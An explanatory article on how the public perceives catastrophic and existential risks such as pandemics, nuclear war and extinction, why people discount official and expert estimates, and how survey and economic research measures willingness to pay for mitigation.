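# Public perception of catastrophic and existential risk, distrust of expert estimates, and willingness to pay for mitigation

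## Catastrophic risk, official estimates and willingness to pay

Economists, psychologists and political scientists study how people judge the chance of a pandemic, a nuclear war or human extinction, whether they believe the estimates that governments and experts publish, and how much they would give up to make these events less likely. These beliefs matter for policy because prevention costs money now, much of it public, and if it works, no disaster happens, so voters who doubt the estimates may see no benefit.

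A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin people on a very large scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to estimates collected in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, could cause an existential catastrophe, though some scholars think groups of people would survive it.

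Estimates of catastrophic and existential risk can differ widely for the same hazard. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at only about 1 in 1,000. Scholars also disagree on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists one proposal of ten million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population, while Shulman and Thornley require five billion deaths. The US Congress set no number in the U.S. Code, which defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" and limits existential risk to human extinction. Experts who give quite different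 probabilities of "catastrophe" may therefore disagree only about what the word means.

### Who publishes the estimates

An *official estimate* is a probability or expected loss announced by a government or by experts speaking with public authority. Some governments collect these estimates in a risk register, a ranked list of the dangers facing a country. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. It places each one on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. The likelihood refers to the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and to the next two for deliberate attacks. The Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the impact of a future pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as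 5–25%.

That entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event once officials have set aside the very unlikely extremes. For the pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. In a companion document on health, the *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), the UK Government warns that its scenarios are "not a prediction". Readers can easily mistake the register's scenario for a forecast, and if the next pandemic is milder, they may conclude that officials exaggerated.

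In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risk and to report again every ten years. The law's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND wrote the first assessment under the law.

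Scientific panels also publish estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives a "likely" range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Other estimates come from forecasters, who include subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in prediction contests. A few scholars publish personal estimates, and the best known is Ord's, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six.

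Shulman and Thornley use Ord's risk estimates for the coming century to calculate one person's chance of dying in a global catastrophe. Ord's estimates are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is roughly 1.85% per decade. They define a catastrophe as killing at least five billion people, out of a world population of fewer than nine billion, so they put the average US citizen's chance of dying in one during the next ten years at about 1%. Nearly all the uncertainty in this result comes from Ord's three estimates, which are his personal judgement.

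### The missing track record

Anyone can check a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a thousand different days by counting how many of those days were rainy. Almost no estimate of catastrophic risk can be checked this way. Even the UK Government's pandemic estimate, a 5% to 25% chance over five years, is hard to test, because five years without such a pandemic would be weak evidence about which end of the range was right. That outcome would occur 95% of the time if the true chance were 5%, and 75% of the time if it were 25%.

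ÓhÉigeartaigh gives three reasons why nobody can attach firm probabilities to human extinction. Some of the events that could cause it are so rare that there is little evidence about them. Others, such as the release of a new kind of weapon, have no precedent, so researchers have to rely on experts' subjective judgement. Still others involve several disasters interacting in ways too complex to assign a likelihood confidently. Natural hazards are a partial exception. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate that these hazards carry a yearly extinction risk below 1 in 870,000. But that record comes from scattered bands of people who did not depend on power grids or food imports, and it contains no information about engineered viruses.

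Astronomers can check an estimate of asteroid risk with further observations, which isn't possible for the risk of nuclear war. They found the 60-metre asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon gave it a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, as Scientific American recounts in *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026). Further observations ruled out an Earth impact within about two months. A roughly 4% chance of hitting the Moon remained until the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) then announced that it would miss by more than 20,000 kilometres. The 3.1% estimate reflected what astronomers knew at the time, and the public could watch it fall to zero as they learned more.

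In one large forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzes predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasters who did well on those 38 did not differ consistently from those who did badly in their views of long-run dangers, and every correlation was close to zero.

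The estimates still have some value. Shulman and Thornley argue that an estimate often need not be accurate to justify action, because it is enough for the risk to exceed some low threshold. That seems right, but citizens must still take somebody's word that the risk exceeds that threshold.

### A citizen who believes the figure

*Perceived risk* is how likely and how severe a citizen believes a catastrophe to be, whatever the official estimate. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the difference between actual and perceived risk the "risk perception gap". For most catastrophes nobody knows the actual risk, so researchers can observe only the difference between perceived risk and the official estimate. *Mitigation* is any measure that lowers the probability of a catastrophe or the loss if it happens, such as a vaccine stockpile, a flood wall or an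 arms treaty. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up, in money or taxes, for a stated reduction in risk.

Economists connect risk estimates to willingness to pay through *expected loss*, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, a citizen who faces a 1% chance of losing 50,000 has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50,000 = 500. If a government programme would cut the chance to 0.5%, her expected loss would fall to 250. If she believes these figures and is *risk-neutral*, caring only about the average outcome, she will pay up to the difference, 250, for the programme.

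Most people are *risk-averse*, meaning they would rather accept a certain small loss than a gamble with the same average loss. At probabilities this low, a risk-averse citizen will pay more than 250, and how much more depends on her wealth. A common assumption is that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each halving of wealth hurts equally. Under this assumption, she will pay up to about 344 if she has 100,000, and up to about 522 if she has only 60,000, because the disaster would then take nearly everything. The American Economic Association compares such payments to an insurance policy for the planet, although insurance pays out after a disaster, while mitigation makes the disaster less likely or less severe.

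*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* applies the same idea to a whole society, defining willingness to pay as the largest fraction of consumption that society would sacrifice to avert a catastrophe. In a related working paper on deaths from catastrophes, the economist Ian Martin puts the value of avoiding major pandemics at 10% or more of annual consumption. This estimate comes from a model rather than a survey of the public.

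### Where disbelief enters the sum

If the risk-neutral citizen will pay only 50 for the programme instead of 250, she could have reached that figure in at least four ways.

She may doubt the probability. If she thinks the true chance of disaster is 0.2% and the programme would halve it, she expects to gain 0.1% of 50,000, which is 50. Or she may accept the 1% but doubt the loss, perhaps because she expects insurance and disaster relief to leave her only 10,000 out of pocket. Her expected gain is then half a percent of 10,000, again 50. She may also accept both figures but think the programme would lower the risk only to 0.9%, which is also worth 50 to her. Or she may believe all the numbers but doubt the honesty of whoever collects the money. If she sees only a one-in-five chance that her payment will reach the programme, paying is worth a fifth of 250 to her, or 50.

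People would ordinarily call all of these citizens distrustful, and anyone who records only the 50 cannot tell them apart. Better evidence about the hazard might persuade the citizen who doubts the probability, but it will not persuade the one who expects officials to keep the money for themselves.

Disbelief can also raise willingness to pay. A citizen who suspects the government of playing down the danger may put the chance at 4%. If she thinks the programme would halve it, she will pay up to 1,000, four times as much as a citizen who trusts the official figure. But she will pay only up to 250, the same as that citizen, if she thinks the programme removes half a percentage point whatever the starting level. So to predict whether someone who rejects an official estimate will pay more or less, one has to know whether she thinks the risk is higher or lower than the estimate and how much she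 thinks the programme would reduce it.

### Measuring what people would pay

Catastrophe prevention has no market price, but researchers can infer willingness to pay from a *stated-preference survey*, in which they describe a hypothetical programme and its cost. Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2021), in *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay...*, surveyed people in six European countries in 2018 and again in spring 2020. Respondents first said how much they would pay each month, through national taxes, for an international system to detect outbreaks. They then imagined a 4% risk of catching a virus that would put them in bad health for a year, and said how much they would pay for the system to cut that risk to 2%. The average answer to the first question rose from €20 a month in 2018 to €28 in the first weeks of COVID-19.

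The survey also exposed a weakness of the method. Judged by expected loss, removing a 4% risk entirely should be worth about twice as much as halving it, and avoiding death should be worth far more than avoiding a year of illness. Yet in 2018 average willingness to pay was between €20 and €23 for all versions, a pattern called *insensitivity to scope*. Himmler and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on their first answer, and they treat their results as a range of values, not a precise price. They also removed 1,643 of about 20,600 answers as "protest answers", which were zeros from people who said that a warning system was the government's job. These zeros reflect people's views on who should pay more than their views on the risk.

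Pike, Shogren and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk*, asked Americans to trade lives saved in one kind of disaster against lives saved in another, rather than against money. They chose this method partly because people struggle with very small probabilities and partly because it spares the researcher from inventing a payment scheme that respondents find credible. In 2013, their respondents wanted nearly 1.5 lives saved from a pandemic in return for giving up one life saved from terrorism.

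In a *disaster game*, laboratory players risk losing real money unless their joint contributions reach a threshold. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and partly repeats the original version, in which six players receive €40 each and have ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund. Each player gives €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reaches the target, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the session. An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. At the highest risk, everyone therefore does far better if the group reaches the target, but only about half the groups did.

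Disbelief in the estimate probably doesn't explain those failures. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* notes that players in such games know the chance of loss from the start. They also know exactly how reaching the target would benefit them, but they can't know whether the other five players will pay their share.

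## How likely, how bad and how urgent people think catastrophe is

Pollsters often try to measure how people see a risk with a single question, such as how worried they are about nuclear war. Someone who answers "very worried" may think nuclear war is likely, may think it is unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance is alarming, or may simply want the government to do more about it. The answer therefore mixes judgments of probability, severity and priority, and people can agree on one of these while disagreeing on the others.

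Little research separates people's judgments of how likely, how bad and how urgent a catastrophe is, and most of it concerns human extinction. ORI's *The End of the World*, an outline of a research project on public views of extinction, calls the existing literature "scanty".

### The chance people give

In a July 2018 online survey, 395 American adults typed in their estimates of the chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. The median estimates were 1%, 5% and 20%. Some respondents read "go extinct" and others "be wiped out", but this made no detectable difference.

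People roughly adjusted their estimates for the length of the period. A constant risk of 5% per century would be about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. The 500-year estimate is close to 23%, while the 50-year estimate is a little below 2.5%, as if people expected the danger to grow. But every respondent gave all three estimates, which probably encouraged them to make them consistent.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American estimate of the risk of human extinction in the next 100 years was 5% in both 2022 and 2024. The median Chinese estimate was 15% in 2023, although the researchers had expected Chinese respondents to be less worried than Americans. The difference may be due to chance, because the comparison included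 only 143 Chinese and 185 American respondents. In both countries, about three-quarters of respondents put the risk at 1% or more.

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. In the 2022 American sample, the mean was 20.1%, four times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. For example, answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 75% have a median of 5% and a mean of about 20%. A journalist could truthfully report that Americans put the chance of extinction at 5% or at 20%, and neither figure is the single "real" public view. The median is more informative for a referendum on a prevention programme, because the middle voter tends to decide the result. The total amount that people would pay depends on everyone's beliefs, including those of the few who gave very high estimates.

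Changing the form of the answer can greatly change even the median. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for the 2022 tournament presented in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

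Other researchers have run into the same instability. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 Americans the same question about the next 50 years, in identical words, and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Six of his eighteen answer options were below 1%. In a 2013 survey across four English-speaking countries, Randle and Eckersley offered no option lower than 1 in 100, which they labelled "no chance, almost no chance". In that survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who typed in their own numbers in 2018.

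The most likely explanation is that people have a feeling, such as "very unlikely", and turn it into whatever small number is easiest to give on the scale in the question. On a percentage scale, that number is usually 0 or 1. In the 2018 survey, 20% of respondents wrote 0 for the next 100 years and 12% wrote 1, while only 4% wrote a number in between. Many said they were fairly sure of their answers, yet 49 of the 395 volunteered afterwards that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

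People appear less pessimistic about extinction if they are asked for its date instead of its probability. Coleman and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, since someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction this century should expect it to come later, if at all. Both figures are harder to reconcile with *End of world beliefs are common*, which reports that one-third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime. Some of them may be thinking of a religious event, which many traditions describe as an upheaval that some people survive.

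### How the public compares with experts

The median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The table shows these estimates next to the public's answers.

| Who answered | Form of the question | Median chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2018 | Percentage, next 100 years | 5% |
| US adults, 2022 and 2024 (Coleman and colleagues) | Percentage, next 100 years | 5% |
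| Chinese adults, 2023 (Coleman and colleagues) | Percentage, this century | 15% |
| US college graduates (Forecasting Research Institute) | Percentage, by 2100 | 5% |
| The same group of graduates (Forecasting Research Institute) | "1 in X", by 2100 | 1 in 15 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Percentage, by 2100 | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Percentage, by 2100 | 6% |

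The tournament's experts do not represent all experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard extinction as one of the most important problems in the world. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two groups argued for four months, with rewards for persuading others, but neither persuaded the other much. The researchers suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that they were right, because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100.

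More recent estimates are no closer together. In October 2025, forecasters answering *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance at 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a mean Metaculus estimate of 5% in March 2026, but for extinction or near-extinction. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. Most of them chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, and the question also covers futures in which humans survive but don't control their own affairs.

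Estimates for catastrophes short of extinction are much higher. The 2022 experts put the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. In the newest figures, from May and June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale, from any cause, at 15% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030.

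The panel's organisers also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. On this question the public was clearly less worried, with a median probability of 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

The public is not generally more or less alarmed than experts. Its 5% estimate for extinction lies between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, but that agreement may be partly due to the percentage scale. Nobody seems to have asked the experts to answer in odds. A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that doing so would change experts' estimates less than the public's, because most experts had already thought about the subject. Wording does affect experts' answers, though. *Is it so much to ask* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median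 date for AI to match humans at all tasks, but 2116 for AI to be able to automate all human labour.

### How bad extinction would be

Most people think human extinction would be bad. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 66% to 70% said so, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest chose neither. The highest-rated reasons it would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

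These reasons conflict when people compare extinction with a disaster that leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because extinction would also destroy everything that humanity might do in the future.

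Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, turned this thought experiment into a survey design, in studies with 2,507 people altogether. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best, 80% of people dying as second and 100% dying as worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who chooses the second must care about something other than the number killed, such as the loss of humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues say that such a person finds extinction "uniquely bad".

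As Parfit expected, most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans did. To find out why, the researchers gave other groups different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized 80% or 100% of people instead of killing them. A third kept the deaths but asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster and go on to a long future. The last version described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

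| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate deaths, which are nearly as numerous in the smaller disaster. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies, people feel this less strongly and focus more on extinction itself. The sterilisation result is the weakest evidence for this explanation, because the American increase from 19% to 29% could have been due to chance. The reminder had a clearer effect in both countries, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about the long term.

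It is harder to say whether they *should* have thought about it. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might lead others to the same view. But they reminded participants of a consideration on only one side. More participants might have kept their first answer if they had also been told that people who never exist cannot miss anything. Philosophers who think carefully about extinction disagree about this too. The utopia version is also a special case, since it guarantees a wonderful future after the smaller disaster, while in reality survivors might never recover.

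People who named existential risk as their most important cause also answered the question. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. The sample is tiny, but their answers differed greatly from the public's. This difference may explain why advocates who describe extinction as uniquely bad fail to persuade an audience that already considers the death of billions about as bad as things can get. A voter with that view has no reason to pay much more for a programme to prevent extinction than for one to prevent a disaster that would kill 80% of humanity.

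### How high a priority it should be

People express strong support for preventing extinction when they don't have to weigh it against other goals. In Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median respondent thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%.

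But when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth. Healthcare came first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and only transport and car crashes ranked below extinction. Individual rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, so some people put it at or near the top despite its low average ranking. The 63% and the sixth place come from different samples, in 2022 and 2024, but the question format probably explains most of the gap, because people can agree that something is a top priority without weighing it against other issues.

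Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before it deserved to be the very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. 71% of American respondents and 64% of Chinese respondents set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standards extinction was not likely enough to be the highest priority.

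A 30% threshold is very high. Even at 5%, the expected number of deaths is 400 million out of eight billion people, not counting anybody not yet born. But it is also sensible to set priorities by how much a government can do. Almost all respondents (92%) thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction may not seem worth taking money from hospitals. Some may also think extinction is bound to happen eventually. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about these beliefs in enough detail to tell.

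The researchers tested whether an argument could change people's priorities. In the first of two experiments, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which the researchers hoped would make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two groups answered almost identically when asked to divide limited resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

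In the second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected losses. One lesson described a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Most people understood the method, and 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. Their priorities and their threshold for making extinction prevention the top priority hardly changed, but their median estimate of the risk fell from 12% to 5%. The training may have made it easier to give a low estimate by showing them that even an unlikely risk can be worth taking seriously.

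Coleman and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities are "relatively fixed". On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritising the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritising extinction risk), untrained participants averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The samples and question order differed, but that shift is far larger than the effect of either intervention. People's priorities may be hard to change by argument and still depend a good deal on how a researcher asks about them.

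In the 2018 survey, people's estimates of the risk were also only weakly correlated with the priority they wanted government to give it (about 0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Persuading people that the risk is higher might therefore do little to increase their support for spending.

### Why lay and expert judgements differ without distrust

In these surveys, nobody read an official estimate of extinction before giving their own, so distrust of a published figure cannot directly explain their answers. Psychologists and economists have found several other reasons why laypeople and experts judge dangers differently, and some would apply even if everyone believed every official figure.

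Laypeople often mean something broader by "risk" than experts do. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how familiar and controllable they were. Slovic called this approach the *psychometric paradigm*. He found that most of the ratings reflected two underlying qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. *Dread* is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. *Unfamiliarity* is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to cause harm. Dread mattered more. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

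In a 1987 review, Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The laypeople also had a fair idea of those numbers and expected few deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year, so telling them the annual death toll would not have settled the disagreement. They ranked nuclear power first because they could imagine a year in which it killed a great many people.

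Lennart Sjöberg, another psychologist, later objected that dread and unfamiliarity predict the average rating of a hazard much better than they predict what any one person thinks. They also may not help explain how people see extinction, which should score as high as anything on both but came sixth out of eight. Perhaps "human extinction" is too abstract to frighten people as a reactor or a terrorist does. Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general and recommend comparing it with specific causes.

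The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people making a choice give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. On the curve they fitted to choices about losses in 1992, a 1% chance of loss counts as if it were about 4%, and a 50% chance as if it were 45%. These weights describe decisions, and a person may decide this way while fully believing that the chance is 1%.

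Other people ignore small probabilities altogether. In a 1993 laboratory study, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey sold insurance against unlikely losses, and many participants bid either nothing or far more than the expected loss. The average of such bids could be close to the expected loss even if few people bid near that amount.

Whether people give a small risk too much or too little weight may depend on how they learned about it. In Tyszka and Zielonka (2020), *Large Risks with Low Probabilities*, a chapter by Idzikowska and colleagues contrasts decisions from description with decisions from experience. People who read that an event has a 1% chance tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn by watching what happens tend to give it too little, partly because they may never see it. A danger with a 1% chance of striking each year has about a 60% chance of not striking in 50 years,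 so people may weigh the description in an official estimate against decades of experience in which nothing went wrong.

Insensitivity to scope, which also appeared in Himmler and colleagues' survey on disease outbreaks, affects how bad people think a disaster would be. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture one exhausted bird and choose an amount based on how that picture makes them feel, and the feeling doesn't change much when there are a hundred times more birds.

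A similar effect can occur when the victims are human. Slovic and colleagues found that people thought it less valuable to save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 250,000 than in a camp of 11,000, apparently because they were responding to the proportion saved. A programme expected to save a million lives in a global catastrophe could therefore seem trivial next to a world population of eight billion.

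Some economists, such as Richard Carson, blame poor survey design for much of this insensitivity and point to well-run surveys in which people offer more for larger benefits. Even then, the amounts often rise much more slowly than the benefits. That isn't always a mistake, since a household's budget does not grow with the number of victims. But a limited budget cannot explain why people who only had to state a probability said extinction had to be so likely before it became the top priority, or why that figure fell by half when people thought about a single city first.

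The economist W. Kip Viscusi has an explanation for misjudged probabilities that makes people look more reasonable. He argues that they treat a stated risk as one piece of evidence and blend it with what they believed beforehand, which statisticians call a *prior*. The perceived risk is then a weighted average:

perceived risk = (*a* × prior + *b* × stated risk) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* measure how much information the person thinks each figure contains. Suppose a citizen's prior for some disaster is 5%, and the government announces a risk of 1%. If she gives the announcement three times as much weight as her prior, she will believe the risk is (1 × 5% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 2%, double the official figure. If the government had announced 20%, she would have believed 16.25%, which is below the official figure. Blending therefore makes people overestimate small risks and underestimate large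 ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues found this pattern in 1978 among Americans, who overestimated deaths from rare causes such as botulism and underestimated deaths from common ones such as heart disease.

Tversky and Kahneman's curve and Viscusi's average both give a small risk too much weight, but the curve implies that people will pay more to reduce it and the average implies that they will pay less. The programme that would halve a 1% risk of losing 50,000 is worth 250 to a risk-neutral citizen who believes the government's figures. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the reduction counts as about 1.5 percentage points and would be worth around 730. A citizen who averages the government's figures with her own prior sees the risk fall only from 2% to 1.625%, because her prior does not change. She would pay about 190, less than the citizen who believes the figures, even though she thinks the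 risk is larger.

A researcher can't tell which of these is happening just from knowing that people overestimate a risk. She would have to show the same people two different official figures and measure how far their beliefs move. If the official risk drops by 0.5 points and the perceived risk drops by 0.375 points, people are giving the official figure three-quarters of the weight.

The citizen in this example may believe the officials are honest, competent and careful, but still think their figure rests on limited evidence or describes the average household rather than her own. Her survey answers could be identical to those of a neighbour who gives the announcement the same weight because he thinks officials aren't fully honest.

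## What it means to distrust a risk estimate, and when it is reasonable

*Distrust* is the degree to which a person gives an official estimate less than full weight. In Viscusi's formula, a citizen who gives the official figure three-quarters of the weight distrusts it by a quarter. Economists sometimes include such a weight in models of what people will pay. But two people who distrust a figure equally will react differently to the next announcement if their reasons differ. More data might persuade someone who thinks the evidence is thin, but someone who suspects a lie will want to know who collected the data.

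### Four reasons to doubt an estimate

People may doubt the experts' competence, and a badly wrong forecast is a good reason to do so, at least on that subject. But competence depends on the task. A physicist may know a great deal about particle collisions and very little about how small a risk must be before the public should accept it.

People may also doubt experts' motives, and they worry about this more with some organisations than with others. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1997 study by Peters, Covello and McCallum, who found that trust in industry depended on whether people thought companies cared about them. Trust in government depended more on whether people thought officials were committed and knew their subject.

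Some people trust the experts but doubt the science. In the 1990s, the Swedish municipality of Storuman held a referendum on whether to host a nuclear waste store. Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg, who studied the vote, found that people could trust the industry's technical skill and still reject its plan. Lennart Sjöberg attributed this to doubt that anyone yet knew all the harm the technology could do. He called confidence in the underlying science *epistemic trust*. People who trust the scientists but lack epistemic trust will not be reassured to hear that the scientists are honest.

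Hu and colleagues compared these kinds of trust in a 2019 survey of 1,091 Chinese adults about genetically modified food. When epistemic trust was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.36 standard deviations lower, other things being equal. The corresponding difference for trust in food, farming and drug companies was only 0.07, and trust in public bodies had no detectable direct effect.

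That comparison probably makes epistemic trust look more important than it is. One of the statements used to measure it was that genetically modified food could have side effects unknown to science. Anyone who agrees with that already sees a risk, so the link with perceived risk is partly built into the questions. Trust in public bodies may also affect perceived risk indirectly. In the same model, people who trusted these bodies saw more benefits in the food, and people who saw more benefits saw less risk. Multiplying the two links (0.32 × −0.39) gives an indirect effect of about −0.12, larger than the direct effect of trusting companies.

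Finally, people may doubt an estimate because other experts reject it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

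An outsider who couldn't tell which group was right could have averaged the two figures with equal weights, giving about 1 in 200. Even someone who gave the engineers only a 10% chance of being right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. The shuttle failed catastrophically on two of its 135 flights. Similarly, someone who trusts the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction and the experts' 6% equally should put the risk at about 3.5%, rather than ignore both groups because they disagree.

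In experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people prefer two experts who agree on a vague answer to two who give precise but conflicting ones. Disagreement can also make people suspicious of the experts' motives, sometimes with good reason. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly safely. Their managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

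### How much people trust governments and scientists

Most surveys ask about trust in general rather than trust in a particular estimate. In late 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 member countries. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had little or none. Trust fell slightly between 2021 and 2023 and has been steady since. According to the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), women, younger adults and people with less formal education trust their governments less than others do.

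The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, put the same question to Americans in spring 2026. Only 27% said they trusted the federal government (*How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*).

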